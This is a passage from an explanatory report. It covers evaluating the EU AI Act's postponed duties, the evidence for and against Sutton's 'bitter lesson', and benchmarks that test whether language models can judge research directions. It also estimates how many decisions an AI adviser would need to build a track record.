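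An exemption allows a more promising comparison. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, high-risk systems already on the market before their duties apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The evaluator could therefore compare hiring systems launched shortly before 2 December 2027 with those launched shortly after. But companies choose their launch dates, and a company whose system would fail the new requirements has a strong reason to launch before that date. A surge of launches in November 2027 would suggest that the two groups differ.

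She could also compare systems sold in the EU with systems sold only elsewhere. For example, researchers could send the same invented job applications to a sample of hiring systems every year. Suppose the gap in shortlisting rates between equally qualified men and women falls from 6 to 3 percentage points in the EU systems and from 6 to 5 in the others. The Act's estimated effect is then a 2-point reduction. If foreign companies copied the EU's requirements, the true effect would be larger.

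This comparison needs measurements from before the duties apply, and preferably from before companies start preparing for them. The postponement gives researchers sixteen extra months to collect them. The Act also requires every member state to have access, by August 2027, to at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new AI systems under supervision. The Commission expects the sandboxes to provide evidence on gaps in the law, but they would be poor evidence of the Act's effects, because companies that volunteer for supervision are probably more careful than the rest.

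The decision to postpone the duties is harder to evaluate, because no member state kept the original date and could serve as a comparison. Evaluators can still check whether the delay served the purpose legislators gave for it, which it will have done if the standards and national authorities are ready by December 2027. They would also have to estimate how much harm the duties could have prevented in the meantime.

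## The bitter lesson as a verdict on AI research strategies

In a short blog post, *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote that 70 years of AI research show general methods that use computation to be "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin." They beat methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge of a subject, such as what makes a chess position strong. Many people in the field accept this verdict, although nobody can observe how AI would have developed if researchers had made different bets.

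Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. If the amount were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better. He names two such methods: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system using data or its own experience.

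Sutton accepts that building human knowledge into a system always helps in the short term, but he argues that progress then levels off, partly because the added knowledge complicates the system and makes it harder to scale up. He also accepts that this approach need not conflict in principle with relying on more computation, though he thinks that in practice the two compete for researchers' time and loyalty.

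### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton supports the claim with four cases.

| Field | What lost | What won |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs built on human understanding of the game | Massive, deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge, used to reduce the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
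| Computer vision | Hand-designed features, such as edges | Deep neural networks, which learn their own features |

The chess result shows that a program can beat the best human without playing like one. It is weaker evidence against building human knowledge into programs. Sutton himself notes that learning played little part in the 1997 program, so people had to supply most of the criteria it used to evaluate positions.

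Go is a cleaner case because the same company, DeepMind, built both kinds of program. AlphaGo started from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel said that AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time, and Sutton replied that the improvement came from doing without human knowledge. The two programs also had different architectures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of removing human knowledge.

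In the 1970s, DARPA sponsored a competition between the rival approaches to speech recognition, and the statistical methods won. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, recalls a quip by the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." Of the four cases, this one supports Sutton best, because the losing methods were tested on the same task at the same time as the winners.

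The change in vision was more sudden. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet entered a standard image-recognition contest. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) reports that AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for only 15.3 percent of images, more than 10 points better than earlier models. But Sutton concedes that such networks still have a few human ideas built in, and his first prominent critic began with that point.

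### The human work inside the winning systems

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. One idea Sutton had conceded is convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so a network doesn't have to learn separately what a dog looks like in each corner. Brooks pointed out that people designed convolution, and that making a network learn it would take many times more computation.

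Brooks also argued that human effort had moved into preparing data. He described a network that misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign, which no person would do because stop signs are red. Engineers could program the network to recognise colours under different lighting, or they could collect and label huge numbers of images until it learned to. Brooks thought the second option built in just as much knowledge, and he called leaving that out of the count "sleight of hand". His better lesson was to consider everything a system requires, including human ingenuity, money and energy.

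This refutes the view that computation alone is enough. It is a weaker objection to what Sutton wrote, because convolution is a general idea about images and contains no facts about dogs or stop signs. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested reconciling the two views by building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but admitted that nobody knows how to do that in general.

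Peike Li offers another defense of the lesson, writing that "human knowledge keeps moving upstream" as machines take over the work below. Researchers first stopped designing features by hand, and Li expects the design of goals and evaluations to follow. On this view, Brooks could always find human work in the newest systems without proving Sutton wrong. But a researcher choosing a project needs to know which kind of human work machines will take over next, and how soon. Li's version of the lesson leaves more of that open than Sutton's does, which makes it harder to refute.

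### The hardware that happened to exist

Another objection is that the winning ideas were lucky in the hardware available to them. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and ordinary processors were too inefficient at this to train a network with many layers. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics chips made for video games were good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

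Before that, from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most mainstream AI research was symbolic, meaning that people wrote down knowledge as logical rules. The main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited this approach well and neural networks badly.

Hooker's history supports Sutton in one respect. Neural networks had fewer supporters and worse tools for decades, and they still won once computation became cheap enough. But the same history shows how unreliable a verdict can be, since someone comparing results in 1985 would have concluded that neural networks had failed. Approaches that perform poorly today may be in the same position. Hooker describes capsule networks, a newer design for vision, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that most researchers now use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, an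 alternative to the transformer design behind today's chatbots.

One could respond that researchers can shape hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also create a market for those chips. But Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, and few people working on an unpopular idea could raise that much. She also acknowledges that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

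### How Sutton chose his cases

Sutton presents chess, Go, speech and vision as prominent examples of researchers learning the lesson late, so he chose them because computation had won, which is a selection effect. Suppose computation had won in only half of all fields. If Sutton had picked four fields at random, computation would have won in all four only about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴), so his list would be fairly good evidence that computation wins more often than that. But if he looked for examples, he could have found four whatever the overall record was.

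Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, notes that all four fields also have goals that are easy to measure. A program either wins at chess or it doesn't, whereas most organisations he has met struggle to say what they want.

Sutton's examples still carry weight because, for decades, they were among the main problems on which AI researchers tested their ideas. A critic would struggle to name an equally prominent problem on which hand-written rules still do best. The lesson is well supported for tasks with a clear score and plentiful data, but much less well supported for other tasks.

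Even Nottingham, a sympathetic writer, says the lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight", when one paper makes a decade of careful work obsolete. Judging by experiments on hindsight bias, the losing side's mistake probably looks more obvious now than it was at the time.

### Twenty years of computer-vision papers

Yousefi and Collins tried to test the lesson on more than a few chosen examples. They took a random sample of about 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Three AI models read each title and abstract and gave it a score from 0 to 10 on each of five questions:

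- Does the work rely on learning rather than human engineering?
- Does it rely on search rather than hand-made rules of thumb?
- Would it improve with more computation?
- Is it general rather than specific to one problem?
- Does it follow mathematical principles rather than imitate human thinking?

The models' scores agreed fairly well on the first four questions but hardly at all on the last. Scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply from 2015 to 2020, while scores for search did not rise.

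Yousefi and Collins then compared each paper's total score with its citations, separately for each year. From 2005 to 2013, the link was positive and statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only two of nine years. From 2014 to 2024, it was significant in ten of eleven. For papers from 2017, each extra point in the total score, out of 50, was associated with about 20 percent more citations.

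The scores were never strongly linked to citations, and in the median year they explained under 3 percent of the variation. Yousefi and Collins write that the scores explained more than 15 percent in some later years, but their results show only one such year, 2015, at 17 percent.

One result goes against Sutton, who considers search one of the two methods that matter most. Among papers from 2016 to 2021 with equal scores on the other questions, each extra point for search went with 26 to 36 percent fewer citations, depending on the year. This may only reflect a poor question, because the instructions listed gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, as a kind of search, so almost any deep-learning paper could have earned a high score. Yousefi and Collins also warn that the five scores are closely related, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

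The study's raters are a more basic weakness. They were models trained on text written after deep learning had become dominant, their instructions explained Sutton's thesis, and no human experts checked their scores. A model that recognises a famous title may give the paper a high score because it is famous, which alone would create a correlation between scores and citations.

Citations are also a poor measure for this purpose, because they reflect attention. When most of a field moves to deep learning, researchers cite deep-learning papers whether or not another approach would have done better with the same effort. The study is decent evidence that computer vision moved in the direction Sutton described, but it can't show that the move was right.

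### Whether large language models confirm the lesson

Sutton published his essay before large language models became central to the field. These models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Since Sutton couldn't have picked them for his list of examples, they look like a fair test of the lesson, and some people think they have settled the matter. The blogger linwk20, for example, writes in *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* that they have already proved the lesson.

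Sutton is less sure. He told Patel that the models clearly use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because such systems can keep gathering data after the supply of human text runs out. If they do, that would be another instance of the lesson. He also complains that today's models get their knowledge when people design them and can't keep learning afterwards, The Decoder reports. At MIT in May 2026, he described his continuing search for an alternative, an agent architecture that contains as little human knowledge as possible, according to The Tech (2026).

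Patel thought a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after practising on problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is different from learning how the world behaves. He accepted that starting with human knowledge need not be bad, but said that in practice it always had been. He speculated that this was because people get locked into that approach.

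In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask objects that learning everything from scratch would waste an enormous amount of computation, since much of what has to be learned is already present in human culture. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel concluded that imitating people and learning from experience complement each other. AlphaGo's history fits both sides, since human games helped it beat leading professionals, but a later program that learned without them beat AlphaGo.

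Much of the disagreement depends on whose knowledge counts. Rogers points out that Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system. Language models confirm the lesson in that sense, since their builders wrote down very few rules of grammar. But the models depend on the knowledge of the people who wrote the training text, and she argues that scaling up increased this dependence. A Go program can generate unlimited practice games, but a language model can't learn a new fact from text until somebody has discovered it and written it down.

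These definitions let people count opposite results as support for the bitter lesson. If language models keep improving, readers like linwk20 can say that computation won, and if another kind of system replaces them, Sutton can say that human knowledge lost. Sutton's prediction to Patel is more useful than either claim because it would be wrong if language models stayed ahead, but he gave no date for it.

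### One model, two scores

A recent result shows how hard it can be to tell what made a system succeed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports Astra's scores with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

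| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. OpenAI had already found in July that enabling two settings could triple Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

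ARC Prize draws no conclusion about the bitter lesson, so any connection is an inference from its figures. Brooks could say that people designed the better harness and that it helped more than extra reasoning. With the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort added 45 points. At low effort, changing the harness added 80 points and cost less ($21,298 instead of $38,166). Someone who saw only the 99.9 percent score might credit the model with the engineers' work.

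Sutton could reply that the harness contains no knowledge of the games. It only lets the model keep more of its own reasoning, which is the kind of general method he recommends. Astra also wrote its own compact rules for how each game worked. A researcher in the 1980s might have written similar rules by hand, but Sutton objected to people supplying the discoveries, and here the model made them.

The result also gives some support to Patel's side of the argument. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. A model that started from human text can therefore learn quickly from new experience, at least in small games with fixed rules. These scores don't show how much of Astra's advantage over Sol came from more computation, better data or better design.

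### The missing comparison and the missing date

To show that one research strategy was better than another, an evaluator would want to give both the same money, people and tools, but this seems never to have happened. Symbolic AI had most of the researchers and the best software for two decades. IBM paid for special hardware to win at chess, and Hooker attributes corporate sponsorship of such projects to the prestige of beating a human champion. Once deep learning succeeded, chip makers designed for it, and money and talented people followed. Each advance made the next easier. The knowledge-based programmes never had comparable resources in this period, so their recent lack of results is weak evidence of what they could have achieved.

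Early symbolic AI is stronger evidence for Sutton, because the better-supported side lost. But it doesn't justify his harsher judgement that attempts to build in human knowledge were "a colossal waste" of researchers' time. That may be fair for speech recognition, where a better method was already winning in the 1970s. A vision researcher in 1985, though, had no way to train a deep network and no reliable way to know when she would. By Sutton's own account, building in human knowledge would improve her results in the meantime, so her choice could have been reasonable even though the approach lost.

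How long she would have had to wait can be estimated. If computation per dollar doubles every *d* years, a method that needs *K* times as much as she can afford becomes affordable after

*t* = *d* × log₂ *K* years.

If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold shortage lasts about 7 years and a ten-thousandfold shortage about 27. The first is only a little longer than a typical project, as Sutton says, while the second is most of a career. Higher budgets would shorten the wait, and slower progress in chips, which Brooks expected, would lengthen it.

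A funder could use the same reasoning to turn the lesson into a forecast. Suppose a knowledge-based system scores 70 on a test and gains 1 point each time its computation increases tenfold, while a general method scores 50 and gains 8. The general method catches up after 20 / 7 ≈ 2.9 tenfold increases, or about 19 years at the same rate of doubling. If it gains only 6 points each time, it needs four increases, or about 27 years. The funder could check both rates of improvement every year or two, long before the general method is due to catch up, and stop relying on the forecast if that method's gains shrink.

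Sutton's essay contains no such numbers, and he has since become more cautious about applying its lesson to the future. He told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years.

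## How well AI models judge research directions

A funder that wants to know which of two methods will work better could also ask an AI model. The model would need research taste, meaning skill at picking problems and approaches before their results are known. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether language models have this skill. They marked the models' answers against very different standards, including expert opinion, later discoveries, citations and experimental results.

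### Agreement with experienced researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

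Before discussion, researchers agreed on the better proposal 53 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 percent only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and then reported with strong confidence, which covered 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from these confident judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that researchers agree 77 percent of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. A more common measure of agreement gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of those pairs.

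Filtering for agreement made the answers more reliable, but it also removed most of the contested choices. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and attributed 17 percent of disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal. They attributed another 44 percent to different expectations about what would work, or different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. A funder most needs advice on choices like these, where experts understand both proposals and still disagree.

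The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would do that well about 4 percent of the time, but with 19 random guessers there would be an even chance that at least one did. Luck is a less likely explanation because Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer, and from 46 to 58 percent when it had to score proposals one at a time.

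Fable 5 also scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up, the model got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, even though the instructions told them not to. Some of the gap between models and researchers may therefore come from misunderstanding the task, which would be easier to fix than poor judgement.

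Even a perfect judge would not score 100 percent, because the researchers' answers contain mistakes. Suppose each pair has one better proposal, and every researcher picks it with the same probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²,

which equals 0.77 when *q* is about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would match a researcher 87 percent of the time. With the original 53 percent agreement, it would match only 62 percent of the time.

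This calculation assumes that one proposal really is better. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, drop that assumption. They asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare proposals, and found that some held opposite preferences about the same pair. Their method scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and then learns how much each researcher cares about each one. In its simplest form, researcher *u* prefers A to B if

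Σ *w*ᵤₖ (*s*ₖ(A) − *s*ₖ(B)) > 0,

where *s*ₖ is a proposal's score on criterion *k* and *w*ᵤₖ is the weight that researcher *u* gives it. If A is 3 points more novel and B is 2 points more general, a researcher who weights the two equally prefers A, while one who cares twice as much about generality prefers B. The full method adds rules for judgements that fixed weights can't capture.

Fan and colleagues report that 15 comparisons per researcher were enough to capture sharply different tastes. A funder could use this to find proposals a particular programme officer would like, but a model that predicted her choices perfectly would also repeat her mistakes.

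### Forecasting later discoveries

Checking predictions against what happened avoids the problem of whose opinion to trust. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Most came from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or lists of popular AI papers. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS-20B. These models are already dated, since TASTE included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

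For some questions, the models had to predict whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. On advances from after their training data ended, they scored between 45 and 53 percent, and Wu and colleagues point out that answering "no" every time would score 57 percent. For other questions, the models had to pick which of four technical approaches would make an advance possible. GPT-5.4 got 79 percent of these right, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

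Comparing the models with a rule of always answering "no" makes them look worse than it should. That rule is right 57 percent of the time because 3,656 of the 6,411 statements are false. But the models' scores appear to give the true statements as a group the same weight as the false ones, and the rule would score 50 percent on that scale. The models therefore did about as well as the rule, at roughly chance level.

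A bigger problem is that some of the statements CUSP counts as false may be true. GPT-4o wrote them by altering true claims, for instance by adding a condition. Another model, Grok-3, then checked that the original paper's abstract no longer supported the altered claim, which doesn't prove that the claim is false. One abstract reports that in certain catalysts, interactions between metals outweigh the effects of the oxide beneath them. In the altered version, this holds for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. CUSP counts that as false, but the abstract doesn't mention particle size, so the claim could well be true.

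Even when GPT-5.4 could search the web freely and find the published papers, it got only 60 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 96 percent of the questions about approaches. A low score without searching is therefore weak evidence of poor foresight. The false statements also don't describe real projects that failed, so the questions can't show whether a model would have warned a funder against such a project.

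The 79 percent figure overstates the models' ability for a different reason. The models know from the question that an advance is coming, and the successful approach is among the options, while a funder has neither clue. When the models had to propose an approach themselves, an AI grader gave GPT-5.4 an average of 5 out of 10.

All six models also tended to expect advances later than they happened, with typical errors of 4 to 26 months. Wu and colleagues warn that this could delay investment in fast-moving fields. But CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, and this selection can make even sensible forecasts look late. Suppose ten similar advances will arrive, one each year, and a forecaster sensibly guesses year five for each. If her guesses are checked after two years, against only the two advances that have arrived, they will seem far too late.

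In a smaller comparison on 100 AI advances, people scored 73 percent on the yes-or-no questions, while GPT-4o scored 52.5 percent. On choosing approaches, people scored 67 percent and GPT-4o scored 40 percent. But GPT-4o was much weaker than GPT-5.4 at choosing approaches in the main test, so this comparison doesn't show that people would beat a current model.

### Citations and journal rank

Citation records can supply thousands of labeled examples. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) paired papers from the same field and period and asked models which had more citations, given only the titles, abstracts and dates. They also trained a model on about 720,000 such pairs. It scored 82.7 percent on the main test and 83.1 percent on papers from 2025, after the period its training pairs covered. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6 percent on the main test.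 TastyBench, an earlier project that Baig and colleagues mention, also measured research taste by citations and how quickly they arrive.

These scores are better than they look, because a model gets credit only if it chooses the correct paper in both orders. A model that guessed again each time would score 25 percent, and one that guessed once and kept its answer would score 50 percent.

The trained model also predicted reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference (88.5 percent) and online attention to papers (86.3 percent). It still beat its untrained version when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so it did more than recognise famous names. Tong and colleagues conclude that AI can learn scientific taste. But the model read abstracts of finished papers, which often state the results, whereas a funder has to choose before there are results. Papers from 2025 have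 also had little time to collect citations, and highly novel work tends to collect them slowly.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train another model to propose ideas. Three other AI models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's about 80 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the trained model may just have learned to write abstracts that sound important.

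Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They used journal rank instead. Experts sorted journals into four tiers, and an automated process reduced recent articles to their research question and theory. The models then guessed each article's tier. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

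The best specially trained model scored 59.2 percent on 120 management research articles, while eleven leading general models averaged 31.1 percent. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6 percent by majority vote, although only about three of them rated each article.

The trained model had an advantage over the editors because it had seen 4,479 labelled examples from the field. It may have learned which topics and theories each journal favours, which would help an author decide where to submit but wouldn't show which questions deserve funding. Editors also normally judge methods and results, both of which Gong and colleagues had removed. Every article in the test had been published somewhere, so the test doesn't show how well a model would spot work that no journal accepted. The researchers call the tiers a proxy rather than a measure of true quality.

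### Which idea works better in an experiment

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a more objective standard. Each question describes two methods from a published AI paper, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asks which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 77 percent of 1,585 pairs right.

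Models without this training scored around 50 percent, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That may be too harsh, because the study also gave credit only for answers that stayed the same when the order of the pair was switched. For example, a model that answered consistently on 80 percent of pairs and scored 52 percent overall would have been right on 65 percent of those consistent pairs.

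On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system was right on 29 (64.4 percent) and the majority view of five experts was right on 22 (48.9 percent), a gap that could easily be chance. Picking the best expert on each topic after the results were known raised the human score to 60 percent.

Researchers tend to publish methods that beat their rivals, so a system could score well by recognising which method was the researchers' own. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the newer idea lost as when it won. They also had a model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as always preferring the more specialised idea. When a shortcut gave the wrong answer, the system was still right 68.5 percent of the time on average.

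The most relevant test for a funder used ideas from an earlier study whose results had never been online. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system compared each idea with an existing method and was right in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6 percent), a small sample. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time. If the existing method won 21 of the 33 comparisons, always choosing it would have given the same score.

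Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering reduced its accuracy on published pairs to 48 percent. Gong and colleagues also found, in management research, that training a model on answers alone worked better than training it to reason first. A funder that used either answer-only system would get a verdict without an argument it could check.

### A judge that knows the ending

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of smaller decisions. The company reviewed real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models, given only the work up to that point, suggested a next step. Another Claude, given the session's outcome as well, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.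 It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions in 51 percent of comparisons and those of a later model, Mythos Preview, in 64 percent.

These percentages are weak evidence about whether models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments where it knew the researcher had gone wrong. A suggestion could win just by differing from what the researcher did. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

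If both rates applied to Mythos Preview, and a share *g* of a researcher's moves were strong, the model would win

0.64(1 − *g*) + 0.20*g*

of the comparisons. That falls below half once *g* exceeds about 32 percent, so the researcher would come out ahead if even a third of her moves were strong.

The judge also knew the ending, and a language model trained on human writing might share people's outcome bias or favour suggestions that resemble its own. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. It is decent evidence that Claude got better at avoiding this kind of detour. But a detour in a debugging session wastes only hours, and the judge could see the result the same day.

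### How later knowledge leaks into a test

Leakage happens when a model being tested on a forecast already has information from after the forecast date. The simplest source of leakage is the model's training data. GPT-5.4's training data ran to August 2025, so when it guessed which papers published up to 2024 had more citations, that data may have included evidence of which ones became famous. Tong and colleagues tested their own models on newer papers to rule this out, but did not report a score for GPT-5.4 on those papers.

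Memory seems to have mattered less in CUSP. GPT-5.4 scored only about 4 percentage points higher at choosing approaches, and about 1 point higher on the yes-or-no questions, for advances made before its training data ended than for later ones. Outsiders can't always check this, because companies don't publish everything their models were trained on.

Searching the web can cause much more leakage. Wu and colleagues measured this by asking GPT-5.4 for the dates of advances made after its training ended, with a score of 1 for naming the exact month. It scored 0.24 without searching, 0.31 when it could see only older pages, and 0.75 when it could search freely. A test that allowed unrestricted searching would mostly measure models' ability to find the answer.

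The question can also reveal the answer, because whoever writes it usually knows the result. Wu and colleagues removed new names and acronyms, and Wen and colleagues told the model that summarised each idea to leave out the results, but neither step removes every clue. For example, a question about whether a very specific kind of painkiller will work in mice by December 2025 was probably written because somebody had already found one that does.

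TASTE has no such leakage, because Claude wrote the proposals for the test and nobody had carried them out. That also means nobody knows whether the proposals the researchers preferred would have produced better research.

### Why the scores don't add up to one skill

| Test | What counts as right | Best model | Guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | A confident researcher's preference | 60% | 50% | 77% |
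| Wu and colleagues, yes or no | Whether an abstract supports the claim | 53% | 50% | 73%, on 100 AI advances |
| Wu and colleagues, approach | The approach that worked | 79% | 25% | 67%, on 100 AI advances |
| Tong and colleagues | More citations | 83% | 25–50% | Not tested |
| Gong and colleagues, management | The journal's tier | 59% | 25% | 42% |
| Wen and colleagues | Better benchmark results | 77% | 25–50% | 49%, on 45 pairs where the system scored 64% |
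| Anthropic | The opinion of a Claude that saw the ending | 64% | No fixed level | The researcher's own move is the comparison |

Averaging these scores would be meaningless. A score of 59 percent is far above chance if guessing gets 25 percent, but only slightly above it if guessing gets 50. Some of the best scores come from models trained on thousands of examples of the same task, and others from general models with no special preparation. No model was tested on all of the tasks, so the scores can't show whether models that do well on one task also do well on the others.

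The few overlaps between studies suggest that judging research takes several different abilities. GPT-5.4 did well at predicting citations and choosing approaches but no better than chance on CUSP's yes-or-no questions, though the doubtful false statements may partly explain that. Leading general models barely beat chance at predicting journal tiers. The strongest evidence for a shared skill is that the model trained on citations could also predict reviewers' scores and online attention. But citations, scores and attention all measure how people respond to a finished paper, and a paper that appeals to reviewers is likely to attract readers and citations too.

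The standards can also conflict. Suppose one proposal would make a popular method slightly faster and another would test whether the method is safe. The first might win more citations and better benchmark scores, while an experienced safety researcher might prefer the second. Training a model on any one of these standards would teach it to favor one proposal without anyone having argued that it is the better choice.

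A model that predicts experimental results could already be useful to a laboratory that can try only one of every two ideas. If the 64 percent accuracy on unpublished projects held up in a larger test, the laboratory would pick the better idea 64 times in 100, instead of 50 by guessing. A foundation choosing between two fields also needs to know what its money would add to each, which none of these tests measures.

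## Whether AI advice on direction and strategy can earn a record

A foundation that asks an AI model which of two fields to enter may never learn whether the answer was good. It can't observe what its money would have done in the other field, and the money makes the chosen field more likely to produce results. By the time any results arrive, the foundation will be using a different model. Asking many models helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

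Researchers have developed several methods that might get round some of these problems, which could otherwise lead a sceptic to conclude that AI advice on strategy will never earn a track record. Before considering the methods, it helps to know how much evidence a record would need.

### How many choices a record takes

Suppose an adviser picks the better of two options 60 percent of the time, which is how often the best model matched experienced researchers in Baig and colleagues' test. To tell this adviser from a coin toss, with the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, an evaluator needs about

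*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)²

independent choices, where *p* is the adviser's true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 70% | about 47 |

Someone also has to judge afterwards which option was better. If that judgment is wrong one time in five, the 60 percent adviser will seem right 56 percent of the time, and the evaluator will need about 540 choices.

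Each of Coefficient Giving's funds makes roughly 36 grants a year. If every grant were a choice between two proposals, one fund would need more than five years to make 195 choices, and then more time for the results to come in. Choices of field are much rarer. Coefficient Giving has 14 funds after twelve years, so if each fund began with one decision to enter a field, the organization would need about 167 years to make 195 such decisions. A laboratory that made five major bets a year would need 39 years. Small choices are far more common. Anthropic found 256 moments it could test in its researchers' working sessions.

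Human advisers lack such a record too. No programme officer has chosen between fields 195 times, so a model's lack of a record is not in itself a reason to prefer the officer's verdict.

The choices must also be independent. If whether the advice is right on one choice has an average correlation of *ρ* with whether it is right on another, *n* choices are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.02, 195 choices are worth 40. Adding more would never bring the total above 1/0.02 = 50. A correlation this small could easily arise if, for example, a model overrates every method that needs a lot of computing power.

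### Many answers to the same question

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A panel of any size with that correlation would be equivalent to at most 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

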